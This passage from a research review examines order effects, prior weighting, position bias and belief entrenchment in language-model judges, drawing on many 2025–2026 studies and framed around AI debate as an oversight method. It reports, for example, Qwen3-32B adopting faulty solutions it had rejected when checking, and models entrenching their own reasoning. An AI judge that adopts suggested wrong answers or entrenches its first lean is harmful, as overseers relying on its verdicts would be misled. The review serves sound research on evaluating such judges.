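Simon and Read propose an informal norm of directionality, under which reasoning should go only from evidence to conclusions, so a conclusion that a judge already holds should not affect how the judge evaluates new evidence. The Bayesian judge would violate this norm if it were applied strictly. Their norm of invariance is a better guide here because it allows a rating to change when something logically relevant has changed.

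What a Bayesian judge cannot do is expect to move in a particular direction. The two possible probabilities of guilt, weighted by how often each will occur, average out to the starting belief:

0.35 × 0.57 + 0.65 × 0.92 = 0.80

If a judge expects to be more convinced of guilt after the next witness, on average over everything the witness might say, then the judge should already be more convinced. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. It also holds for the judge's estimate of the witness's reliability, which averages 0.5 across the two answers.

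A judge who counts the testimony twice violates it. Suppose the judge hears "innocent", correctly lowers the witness's reliability to 0.29, and then uses that lower figure to weigh the same testimony. The probability of guilt then falls to 0.69 instead of 0.57. If the witness says "guilty", the same mistake raises it to 0.94 instead of 0.92. The probability-weighted average of the two results is now 0.85, so even before the witness speaks, the judge can expect to drift towards guilt. This makes precise what it means to re-rate the evidence too much.

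A single case can't reveal the drift, because even a Bayesian's belief moves up or down in each case. Researchers need many cases, which they can combine in a statistic such as the Martingale Score, the slope from regressing changes in belief on starting beliefs. The starting beliefs also have to be reasonable. If only half of the defendants in these cases were guilty, a judge who started at 0.8 and updated perfectly would fall to 0.75 on average. Overconfident starting beliefs could therefore hide a tendency to entrench, or make sound updating look biased.

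The wording of a rating question matters for the same reason. A rational judge's answer to "Is this witness reliable?" depends on which way the judge leans, but the answer to "How much more often would a witness of this kind say 'innocent' about an innocent person than about a guilty one?" does not. That answer is three times as often (0.75 against 0.25), whether the judge starts with a 0.2 or 0.8 probability of innocence. This number, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the testimony points to innocence. In the libel case, students instead rated beliefs about the dispute that a rational reader could revise, such as whether Smith's message was well founded.

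### Too much or too little weight on the earlier belief

A judge can also go wrong without misjudging any piece of evidence, by giving the wrong weight to what it believed before. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, developed a theory of this for language models that receive a suggested answer from a user, a tool or another model. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, +2 means a probability of 88%, and −2 means 12%. In its simplest form the theory says:

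new log-odds = prior weight × old log-odds + evidence

A Bayesian gives its prior a weight of one. When new information arrives, a judge with a higher weight counts its earlier belief too heavily, and a judge with a lower weight partly discounts it.

Kawada and Kellis also work out how large the evidence term should be for a rational judge. It depends on how often the source is right and how likely it is to suggest this particular answer by mistake. Suppose a question has five possible answers, and a source suggests the correct one with probability 0.8 and each wrong one with probability 0.05. Its suggestion favours that answer over each alternative by 16 to 1, which adds about 2.8 to the log-odds. The calculation leaves out the judge's own opinion because the old log-odds already include it.

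Suppose a judge with no initial opinion hears evidence worth +2 for wiring, then evidence worth −2. A Bayesian judge returns to 0. A judge with a prior weight of 1.3 shows primacy, ending at 1.3 × 2 − 2 = +0.6, a 65% probability of wiring. If the prior weight is 0.5, the judge shows recency and ends at 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1, or 27%.

The difference grows with the number of messages, because the judge applies the prior weight to all the earlier evidence each time a new one arrives. In a debate with six equally strong speeches, a judge with a prior weight of 1.3 would count the first speech 3.7 times as heavily as the last. With a weight of 0.5, the first speech would count for about 3% as much as the last. Order makes no difference to a Bayesian if the sources are independent. But a rational judge should ignore a second source that merely copies the first, so giving less weight to a later message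 isn't always a mistake.

A coherence shift changes the evidence term of the formula. A judge with a correct prior weight of one might discount any evidence against its lean by 30%. After receiving evidence of +2 and then −2, it would end at 2 − 1.4 = +0.6. The judge with a prior weight of 1.3, who accepted the contrary evidence at full value, reached the same verdict.

| Judge | Final log-odds after +2, then −2 | Final log-odds after −2, then +2 | Strength given to the second item |
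|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Prior weight 1.3 | +0.6 | −0.6 | 2 |
| Discounts contrary evidence by 30% | +0.6 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| Prior weight 0.5 | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| Prior weight 0.5, and discounts contrary evidence by 30% | −0.4 | +0.4 | 1.4 |

Reversing the order does not distinguish the second and third judges, since they still agree. Changing the strength of the evidence helps only a little. If the second item is worth −4, the judge with the higher prior weight ends at −1.4 and the one who discounts by 30% ends at −0.8. But a judge whose lean of 2 makes it take a fixed 0.6 off any contrary item would also end at −1.4. For any pattern of verdicts that a prior weight can produce, some rule for re-rating the evidence produces the same pattern.

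The last row matters for interpreting studies of models because a judge can give its earlier belief reduced weight and still underrate evidence against it. Its verdicts then show a recency effect that masks the coherence shift. Kawada and Kellis measured prior weights between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models on arithmetic problems. These weights count against a general tendency to stick to a first answer, but they don't show how the models rated the evidence.

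If the discount grows as the judge becomes more confident, the damage can be much larger. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale Law School, simulated a judge who exaggerates each likelihood ratio in proportion to the current odds. Eight pieces of evidence, four for each side, should have produced a tie, but the judge reached a very confident verdict for one side or the other, depending on the order. In 100 randomly generated cases, far fewer ended up close than under Bayesian updating. With a 95% standard of proof, most of the resulting errors were false convictions, because a close case should end in acquittal anyway, so tipping it towards innocence doesn't change the verdict. The group made up the size of the exaggeration for illustration, so the simulation shows what such a bias could do, not how common it is.

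### The test that these results call for

A coherence shift and a wrong prior weight can lead to the same verdict, so an experiment has to collect ratings of the evidence. Because a rational judge may also change some ratings, the experiment has to be designed so that rational updating and a coherence shift would produce different ratings.

The experimenter first collects ratings of each item in isolation, with no mention of the fire. The questions should be about the strength of evidence in general, for example how much more often investigators find solvent after arson than after an electrical fire. This is easier with a language model than with a person, who remembers the first rating, because the experimenter can put each question to a fresh copy of the model. Kawada and Kellis similarly used separate trials to measure how likely a model was to give an answer unprompted, whether it accepted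 that answer when asked to check it, and whether it adopted the answer when someone suggested it.

Next, the experimenter assigns the lean at random. Half of the judges might read that an electrician admits to leaving a cable bare, and the other half that a camera filmed someone carrying a petrol can. Because the assignment is random, the judges' ratings can't have produced their leans. Holyoak and Simon ruled this out in the libel case by using two versions of Smith's past.

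The rest of the evidence should then arrive in an order that is also random and independent of the assigned lean. Otherwise the judge might give an item a low rating because it came late, and the experimenter would mistake this for an effect of the lean. The order of the rating questions should be randomized in the same way. Holyoak and Simon shuffled theirs so that no student saw them in the same order twice.

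The judge rates the items again before and after giving its verdict, because a shift that appears only after the verdict could be a justification for it. Researchers should also check, as in the libel experiments, that the ratings of most items move together within the same judge.

The assigned fact is itself evidence, so an electrician's admission may rightly raise a judge's trust in the neighbour who saw the lights flicker. But the admission has no bearing on how many honest owners raise their insurance in a given year, which the two sides would dispute because the arson case depends on that number being small. If judges who read the admission give a higher number than judges who read about the petrol can, rational updating can't explain the difference. The comparison between the Internet and a newspaper served the same purpose in the libel case.

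The experiment also needs some questions that are irrelevant to both sides' cases, such as how many warehouses have sprinklers. Under both Bayes' rule and the network, the answers to these questions should not follow the lean. If they do, something else is causing it, perhaps a habit of giving more extreme scores after reading one kind of story.

Even a clear shift in the ratings may not have affected the verdict, because a model doesn't always act on its own assessment of an answer. In one of Kawada and Kellis's tests, Qwen3-32B rejected every faulty solution to a set of logic problems when asked to check them, but adopted every one when asked to solve the same problems with those solutions provided. An experimenter can look for a connection by checking whether each judge's later ratings predict its verdict better than its isolated ratings do. A stronger test is to change a rating directly,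 for instance by giving the judge a reliable figure for how often solvent turns up after electrical fires, and see whether the verdict moves by as much as the new figure implies.

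## Experiments that change the order of evidence

Most experiments on models are simpler than the test described above. Researchers give a model the same evidence in different orders and compare its answers. This shows how much an item's position affects the answer, and whether models tend to stick with whatever they read first.

### Proposed answers to sums

Kawada and Kellis measured their prior weights with sums such as 4 × 28 + 15. They recorded the probability a model gave each possible answer, then told it that a tool or a user had suggested a particular wrong answer, such as 137 instead of 127, and recorded the probabilities again. Suppose a model initially favours 137 over 138 by one unit of log-odds. If the source is equally likely to make either mistake, a Bayesian should end up one unit more confident in 137 when 137 is suggested than in 138 when 138 is suggested. The nine models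 showed only 0.20 to 0.65 of that difference.

These weights imply a recency effect, and they depend on the source of the suggestion. They ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 when a user made the suggestion and from 0.00 to 0.44 when it came from a tool. Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, kept 0.60 of its earlier preference after a user's suggestion and none after a tool's.

A low prior weight doesn't rule out a coherence shift, because the measurement combines how much of its earlier log-odds a model keeps with how much those log-odds affect its response to a suggestion. A model with a measured weight of 0.5 might keep half of its earlier log-odds and treat every suggestion alike. Or it might keep only 0.3 of them and give a suggestion an extra 0.2 for each unit by which it already favoured that answer. The final probabilities would be the same in both cases.

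Kawada and Kellis also gave the models two messages, in both orders. The later message had more influence in all nine models, but the effect was weaker than the prior weights predicted. The prediction was nearly right for Llama-3.3-70B but more than ten times too large for Qwen3-32B. Applying a prior weight repeatedly across a six-speech debate could therefore greatly overestimate the recency effect. A second message that agreed with the first also had less effect than the first, whereas a strong coherence shift should make agreeing evidence more persuasive. A second message that only repeated the first had little effect, as it would on a rational judge.

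It is unclear how much of this applies to arguments. A proposed answer is already a verdict, so a model can adopt it without weighing anything. An answer such as 137 also leaves little to reinterpret, unlike a trace of solvent, which could point to arson or to a cleaning cupboard. The suggestions also had median evidence terms of about 7 to 36 units of log-odds. Even 7 units multiply the odds by more than 1,000, and few arguments in a real dispute are that strong. The results probably apply best when a debater or critic simply asserts an answer.

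### Letters, coins and dice

*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) used much weaker pieces of evidence. Seven models saw a series of letters, one per turn, and had to say which of two target letters had appeared more often. A typical series had 40 letters, split roughly 22 to 18. Every letter should count equally, so giving some letters more weight than others is an error.

When the models answered directly, the last letters had by far the most influence, and the first few had slightly more than the middle ones, which had hardly any. When the models could reason before answering, all the letters had nearly equal influence. The models saw the same letters in both cases, so the difference arose after the evidence was complete. In the reasoning that Xue and colleagues inspected, models went back through the letters and wrote out a count.

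The direct answers were little better than guesses, so this recency effect comes from judges that were mostly failing at the task. Over ten games in one conversation, with feedback after each, the direct answers got worse and the recency effect grew stronger, yet the models became more confident.

Earlier experiments with random numbers also found that models give more weight to recent evidence. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models' forecasts over 100 coin flips were consistent with those of a Bayesian who slightly discounts all earlier evidence at each new flip. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, got similar results from small Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with dice and with numbers drawn from a bell curve. The discount works like a prior weight below one. In both studies, instruction-tuned models discounted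 old evidence more than their base versions did.

Some forgetting made sense in the second study because the die's favoured face changed halfway through. The facts about a fire don't change during a debate, so a judge doesn't have the same reason to forget earlier evidence.

### Scientific findings

The evidence for primacy comes from tasks with more content. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, given ten experimental results. Only one result was relevant, and it supported the hypothesis. They put it first, fourth, seventh or tenth and filled the other places with the same neutral results in the same order. They ran 256 cases in each of three fields.

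The table shows how much higher the model's final belief was when the important result came first than when it came later. The unit is the deciban, and an increase of ten decibans multiplies the odds by ten. The last column converts each effect into a probability, for a model that would have said 50% if the result had come later. Ibis0 is a family of models that the researchers made by training Qwen3-30B-A3B to give accurate probabilities.

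| Model | Effect of coming first (decibans) | 50% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, number only | +1.01 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, direct answer | +0.69 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, direct answer | +0.18 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 48.4% |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | 48.4% |

Four of the seven models showed primacy, two slightly favoured later evidence, and GPT-5.6-sol showed no clear effect. All the effects were small. No model had to weigh a strong reply against an early lean, because everything else in the list was neutral. The primacy could mean that neutral results looked more supportive once the model had a lean, which would be a coherence shift. A prior weight slightly above one would also produce primacy.

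A second test by Igoe and colleagues comes closer to measuring how one piece of evidence affects another. They paired a supporting result with an equal and opposite one, and compared the effect of the pair with the sum of the two separate effects. The gap was 7.5 decibans for Qwen3 answering directly and 0.3 for GPT-5.6-sol. However, they averaged each pair's effect over both orders to remove order effects, which would also cancel out any tendency to favour whichever result comes first and mark down the other by a fixed proportion.

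### Conflicting documents, images and recordings

*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026) reports larger primacy effects in Gemma 4-e4b. The model read two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and had to choose one. Fitch used 13 pairs of words and swapped both the order of the documents and the word each one recommended, so that a general preference for one word could not affect the result.

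The first document had an advantage in all ten versions of the test. Moving a recommendation from second place to first multiplied its odds by 1.4 to 5.9, depending on the wording. The advantage tended to be larger when the documents were identical except for the recommended word. When the text presented one document as an official guideline and the other as a recent update, that difference mattered about four times as much as position.

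In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six models an attached image or recording and a text that contradicted it, and told them to answer from the attachment. The models did so more often when the attachment came after the text, by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Order made little difference when the text was irrelevant, so the effect depended on the conflict. When the researchers replaced the image with a second text, the effect ranged from −11.4 to +55.6 points, with no consistent direction. Debate judges mostly read text, so the image results are a poor guide to how they will behave.

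### Two answers side by side

Researchers have the most data on order from pairwise judging, because position bias is easy to check. They show a judge two answers, swap their order, and see whether it still prefers the same one. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did this with 1,120 pairs of answers, *LLMAdBench* (2026) with chatbot answers containing advertising, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) with long texts. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used news article summaries cut to a similar length, because judges tend to prefer longer ones.

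| Study | Judge | Inconsistent after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 25.3% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 44.4% |
| | Llama3-8B | 76.2% |
| *LLMAdBench* | Average of eight judges | 31.4% |
| *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* | GPT-5.2 | 55.6% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% |
| Zarei and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120b (lowest) | 24% |
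| | DeepSeek-V3.1 (highest) | 53% |

The studies differ in difficulty and in how they treat ties, so the table can't be used to rank the judges. DeepSeek-V3.1's choices weren't random, even though it contradicted itself on 53% of pairs and a coin toss would do so on half. When the article came before the summaries, its contradictory choices favoured the first summary 52 times as often as the second.

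Other judges prefer the second answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders for 794 pairs and the first in both orders for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more balanced, with 68 pairs for the second and 38 for the first. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50% for each of 21 judges. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. This measure can miss a judge that often changes its choice when the answers are swapped but favours each position equally often.

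Position bias reveals little about how a judge weighs a sequence of evidence, because the two answers are the options being judged, not arguments about a shared question. A judge might assess both answers the same way in either order, then add half a point to whichever comes first. Swapping two answers that differ by 0.3 points would then change the winner, but swapping two that differ by 2 points would not. A prior weight instead multiplies the earlier evidence, so its effect grows as that evidence gets stronger.

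The results broadly fit the idea of a small bonus. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had judges decide which of two texts was easier for students, and compared their choices with teachers' rankings. Position bias occurred mostly when the texts were close in difficulty, and a judge's overall bias poorly predicted how well it ranked the texts. Zarei and colleagues likewise suggest that judges rely on position when they see little difference in quality. But a judge that leaned towards the first answer and then marked down the second would also change its choice mostly on close pairs. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need the judge's score for each answer on its own as well as its score in the comparison.

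### Why the directions disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the layout of the prompt. Zarei and colleagues moved the article from before the summaries to after them. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. The same judge could therefore show primacy when the article came first and recency when it came last.

The position of the instructions can also reverse a result. An earlier study found that models relied less on an image when it came last, but its instructions moved with the text. When Li and colleagues repeated the test on one small model, putting the image last reduced correct use of it by 28.6 points. When they kept the instructions at the start, putting the image last increased correct use by 9.5 points.

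A claim may also have more influence when it is close to the question. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026), models relied more on whichever claim came immediately before the question. This effect can't explain Fitch's result, because the question followed the second document and the model still favoured the first.

Small Gemma 4 models showed recency with sums and primacy with documents. The tasks were very different, and the model versions may have been too. Kawada and Kellis used models tuned to follow instructions, while Fitch describes hers as pre-trained. The coin and dice experiments suggest that instruction tuning strengthens recency, but nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

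Reasoning changes order bias but doesn't always reduce it. It nearly removed recency in the letter task. In the scientific task, it moved both Qwen3 and Ibis0 away from primacy by about half a deciban. This brought Qwen3 closer to zero but left Ibis0 with a slightly larger bias in the other direction. In *Reliability without Validity*, reasoning models generally had less position bias, but the researchers expected three of them to have a bias below five percentage points, and only one did.

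A single model may also have both tendencies. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) reports that networks trained to recall lists showed strong primacy if they processed text only from left to right, while a network that could read in both directions did not. The paper links recency to training data in which the model often needs the most recent information next. Later information is sometimes better. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models had to follow the more up-to-date of two sources, and they were generally more accurate when that source also came later in the prompt.

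### Arguments in a different order

Few of these studies use real arguments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Language models wrote arguments for each side, and other models decided the cases. Suttle and Lillis also varied the order of the arguments to test for position bias. Because these cases had divided experienced judges, even a slight bias could change the winner.

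A judge whose verdict changes with the order of the arguments might have lost track of the early ones, or reinterpreted the later ones to fit the verdict it was already leaning towards. An experiment that records only the winner cannot distinguish between these explanations.

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) went further and had models rank the individual arguments in a debate by strength. It compared their rankings with those from a formal method that calculates each argument's strength from the arguments supporting and attacking it. Shuffling the arguments while keeping these relations the same generally made the models' rankings agree less with the formal method's. Order can therefore affect how a model assesses particular arguments, but the models may just have found the shuffled debates harder to follow. In a coherence shift, arguments for the favoured side would rise in the rankings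 and those against it would fall, which a measure of overall agreement cannot show.

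## Experiments that ask for an early verdict or track belief

Some researchers ask a model for a verdict before it has all the evidence, or record its confidence as it reads and reasons, because a final verdict doesn't show when the judge settled on it. These experiments can show how far a belief moved and in which direction, but most don't show how the model rated the arguments that moved it.

### Criminal cases with an interim verdict

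In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 a test that Wojciechowski and colleagues designed for people. The test uses six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts. Each case presents the charges, then a block of incriminating evidence and a block of exonerating evidence, in either order. The judge then rates the probability that the defendant committed the crime, from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty).

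In about half of the trials, the model also had to give an interim verdict on the same scale after the first block, and that verdict stayed in the conversation. Each model completed 720 trials, every one in a new session. The human results came from 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence attorneys, who gave 715 final ratings. The table shows the average final ratings.

| Judge | Incriminating first, no interim verdict | Incriminating first, interim verdict | Exonerating first, no interim verdict | Exonerating first, interim verdict |
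|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.24 | 4.77 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 4.75 | 5.02 | 5.35 |
| People | 4.54 | 4.00 | 5.38 | 5.77 |

Both models showed a recency effect. Without an interim verdict, moving the incriminating evidence from first to last raised the average rating by 1.23 points for GPT-4o, 0.23 for GPT-5.2 and 0.84 for people. The model trials drew their cases at random, and some defendants seemed much guiltier than others, so the mix of cases could explain part of a gap as small as 0.23. After adjusting for the case, Bessis and colleagues still found the effect in GPT-5.2, though it was weaker than in GPT-4o.

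The recency effect grew in all three groups when they stated an interim verdict, to 1.80 points for GPT-4o, 0.60 for GPT-5.2 and 1.77 for people. It should have shrunk if stating a verdict protected the first impression.

The interim verdict affected the groups differently. People who gave one ended up closer to whichever evidence came last. Wojciechowski and colleagues describe this as evaluation bias, and they found no sign that legal professionals were less prone to it than lay people. GPT-4o gave higher guilt ratings after an interim verdict in both orders. When the incriminating evidence came first, that looks like sticking to a first impression, but when the exonerating evidence came first, it is a move away from one. The interim verdict affected GPT-5.2 only when the exonerating evidence came first.

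Nobody knows why an interim verdict made GPT-4o harsher. Bessis and colleagues suggest that the model may have been reacting to its own earlier number or to having to answer twice. Asking it an unrelated question halfway through would help separate these explanations, but they did not run that test.

Reversing the blocks also changes which one is next to the final question, and models can give more weight to text near the question. The models had to answer with only a number, so judges that reason first may behave differently. Rewording the instructions did not remove the recency effect from either model. Because the models rated only guilt, a coherence shift could have gone undetected. In experiments on people by Engel and colleagues, a coherence shift occurred alongside recency.

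Another simulated trial found the reverse pattern. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports "sticky early impressions" among model jurors in controversial criminal cases. The jurors read the background and evidence together, then an emotional statement from the defendant. The statement may contain little new evidence, so it may be reasonable for a juror not to change its view after reading it.

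### A model's own first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, studied how seeing its earlier answer affects a model. They asked the small model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, and measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options. A second prompt asked for a final answer and either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx".

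The second prompt also described advice from another model, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. It gave the adviser's accuracy as between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented the adviser, which let them choose both its advice and its stated accuracy. They tested Gemma on 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations.

The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was from that of a Bayesian with the same starting confidence and the same advice.

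| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 21 points too high |
| Agrees | 5 points too high | 9 points too high |
| Disagrees | 30 points too low | 9 points too high |

Gemma changed its mind in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when that answer was hidden. When the advice disagreed with its first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. But Gemma also gave disagreeing advice too much weight. With the first answer hidden, such advice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as it would have lowered a Bayesian's. Agreeing advice changed its confidence 1.1 times as much as it would have changed a Bayesian's.

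These results are compatible because two separate influences act on the model's confidence. Seeing its own answer raises it, and disagreeing advice lowers it too much. When both are present, the increase offsets much of the decrease, so the model looks stubborn. Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the average boost from seeing the answer and found that disagreeing advice still had twice the effect it should have.

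When the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different model, seeing it no longer made the model more likely to stick with it. The model changed its answer in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. On a task that it could do perfectly, Gemma rejected a planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't just copying what it saw. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck more often to answers they could see.

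Kumaran and colleagues attribute the response to advice to a special sensitivity to contradiction, but a low prior weight could produce much the same pattern. Suppose a judge with a prior weight of 0.5 is 88% confident and receives advice from a source that is right 80% of the time. The judge counts all advice, whether it agrees or disagrees, at 1.8 times its proper strength.

| Advice | Bayesian's new confidence | This judge's new confidence |
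|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 97% | 97% |
| Disagrees | 65% | 18% |

This judge seems to handle agreement perfectly and to overreact to disagreement by a factor of three, even though it treats both kinds of advice alike. Discounting its earlier belief offsets the extra weight it puts on the advice when the two agree, but compounds the error when they disagree. A prior weight of 0.5 is also within the range that Kawada and Kellis measured. This may not be the whole explanation, since Kumaran and colleagues found that a statistical model with separate weights for agreeing and disagreeing advice predicted the answers to another set of questions better than simpler models did.

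Neither explanation involves a coherence shift, which should make a judge underrate disagreeing advice. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the models showed no confirmation bias in this experiment. They could not fully test for it when the first answer was visible, because in most cases where the advice agreed, confidence was already above 90% and had little room to rise.

GPT-4o therefore kept to its visible answers about latitude, but giving interim verdicts in the criminal cases did not make it keep to its first impression. This is possibly because the latitude question was complete from the start, whereas an interim verdict in a criminal case is based on only one side's evidence. A judge has good reason to abandon that verdict after seeing the other side's evidence.

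Models can also start with a preference learned in training. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) tested models' investment preferences by giving them evidence weighted against those preferences. Models with strong preferences rarely reversed their decisions, and Qwen3-235B, which had one of the strongest, was among the least likely to. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) tracked models' stated beliefs as they read more text. On progressive topics, a belief that had not shifted early usually stayed stable, even when the text became much longer. Neither study determines whether beliefs stay stable because the model discounts later text or because that text adds little.

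### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for a pattern in how models' beliefs change across many questions. Their method has four steps:

1. A model reasons about a yes-or-no question in writing, or two copies of it debate the question.
2. GPT-4o, acting as a separate judge, estimates the probability of "yes" at the start and after each step of the reasoning or debate.
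3. The researchers subtract each probability from the next one to get the change in belief.
4. They fit a straight line to the results from all the questions, where M is the Martingale Score:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

A score of 0.10 means if one belief starts 10 points higher than another, it moves, on average, 1 point further upwards. For a Bayesian, the score should be zero, because the starting belief can't predict the direction of the change (the martingale property). A positive score means beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

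Each published score covers a single step, so the effect of a small score can compound over several steps. With a score of 0.10 at every step, a 10-point difference between two beliefs would grow to about 16 points after five steps.

He et al. used three kinds of question. The first kind, taken from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket, asked for forecasts of real events. The second came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. The third asked the model to decide, from a research paper's abstract and reviews, whether a leading machine learning conference should accept the paper.

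They tested six models with three system prompts each, which gives 18 scores for each combination of question type and method. In chain of thought, a single model reasons step by step. The averages below come from the published scores.

| Questions | Chain of thought: average score | Significantly above zero | Debate: average score | Significantly above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 15 of 18 | −0.010 | 0 of 18 |
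| r/ChangeMyView | 0.102 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.057 | 15 of 18 | 0.143 | 11 of 18 |

Of the 54 chain-of-thought scores, 51 were positive. The three exceptions all came from paper review, with a prompt that told the model to argue only for what it already believed. That prompt should have produced the most entrenchment, but two of the three scores were significantly below zero, so either the models behaved unexpectedly or the measure didn't work as intended.

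He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment overall. On forecasting, none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero, but some were not especially small. DeepSeek R1 without a system prompt scored 0.056 in debate, which was not significant, while its smaller score of 0.021 with chain of thought was significant. The debate scores are less precise, so they don't rule out entrenchment of the size found with chain of thought.

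On paper review, debate produced much higher scores than chain of thought. The two methods are hard to compare directly, because a debate step may contain more argument than a chain-of-thought step. If the result holds up, it matters for oversight, because judging a paper from conflicting reviews resembles judging the disputes that debate is supposed to settle.

The scores are also surprising compared with the prior weights from Kawada and Kellis. On a log-odds scale, a prior weight of 0.5 corresponds to a slope of −0.5, since each new message removes half of the earlier belief. Models seem to discount their beliefs heavily when someone else proposes an answer, but build on them slightly when they reason for themselves.

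### How reliable the score is

Noise in the measurements tends to push the score down. Suppose GPT-4o accidentally rates a starting belief 5 points too high and rates the next step correctly. The belief then seems to have started high and fallen, although it never moved. If the errors at the two steps are independent, the result is:

measured score = reliability × true score − (1 − reliability)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in measured starting beliefs that reflects real differences. If reliability is 0.95, a true score of 0.10 is measured as 0.095 − 0.05 = 0.045, and the average debate score of −0.010 on forecasting would correspond to a true score of about 0.04. Entrenchment can therefore go undetected even when starting beliefs are measured quite accurately.

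He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of three other models and two people, and found correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. If the disagreement among the raters were all independent noise, it would have made nearly every score negative. Most scores were positive, so the errors at neighbouring steps were probably similar and largely cancelled out when the researchers subtracted one rating from the next. Similar errors are plausible because GPT-4o rated all the steps of a trace in a single response.

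Rating the steps together creates a bias in the other direction. The instructions told GPT-4o to rate each step using only that step and the ones before it, but it could see the whole trace. If the reasoning ends in a confident "yes", GPT-4o may rate the beginning slightly higher too. Suppose each starting rating is shifted by 10% of the later change in belief, and the changes have a quarter of the variance of the starting beliefs. A perfectly Bayesian trace would then score about 0.02, more than half the average for chain of thought on forecasting.

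Underconfidence would also raise the score. Suppose that claims a model rates at 60% are true 61% of the time, and claims it rates at 40% are true 39% of the time. If reasoning corrects these beliefs, they move one percentage point further from 50% on average. The score would then be 0.10, and the model would appear entrenched even though it was getting better at the task.

To check whether entrenchment does harm, He and colleagues compared Martingale Scores with accuracy, measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. On forecasting with chain of thought, their fitted line gave a Brier score slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero, and above 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0.04.

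This counts against the idea that the models were only correcting underconfidence. However, the comparison used the absolute value of the Martingale Score, so it treated overcorrection the same as entrenchment. It also compared different models and prompts. He and colleagues adjusted for these differences in a further analysis, but such a correlation can't show that entrenchment caused the errors. They acknowledge that they did not demonstrate the link for paper review, where the scores for debate were highest. They also found that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average.

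It is unclear whose beliefs the score describes, because the instructions asked GPT-4o for its own assessment as an independent observer. If a model writes one-sided reasoning in favour of its first guess and GPT-4o finds it persuasive, the score will be positive. That could be the fault of the first model, for leaving out the other side, or of GPT-4o, for failing to allow for the omission. The second fault is closer to the problem of an AI judge in a debate, but the score can't distinguish between the two. It also can't distinguish a prior weight above one from a coherence shift, because it contains no ratings of individual arguments.

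### Ratings of the evidence itself

No published study seems to have asked a model to rate arguments in isolation, give a verdict, and then rate the same arguments again. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) notes that research on confirmation bias in models has mostly looked at the positions they take or the answers they give. Two studies come closer to testing ratings before and after a verdict.

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, asked models how each new fact affected a conclusion, separately from whether the conclusion held. Their puzzles use invented words so models can't rely on what they already know. For example, a model might read that kitylus are normally heavy and that Atool is a kitylu, and conclude that Atool is heavy. It then learns that Atool is an exception. The model has to say whether Atool is heavy and, in a separate question, whether the new fact strengthened that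 conclusion, weakened it or had no effect.

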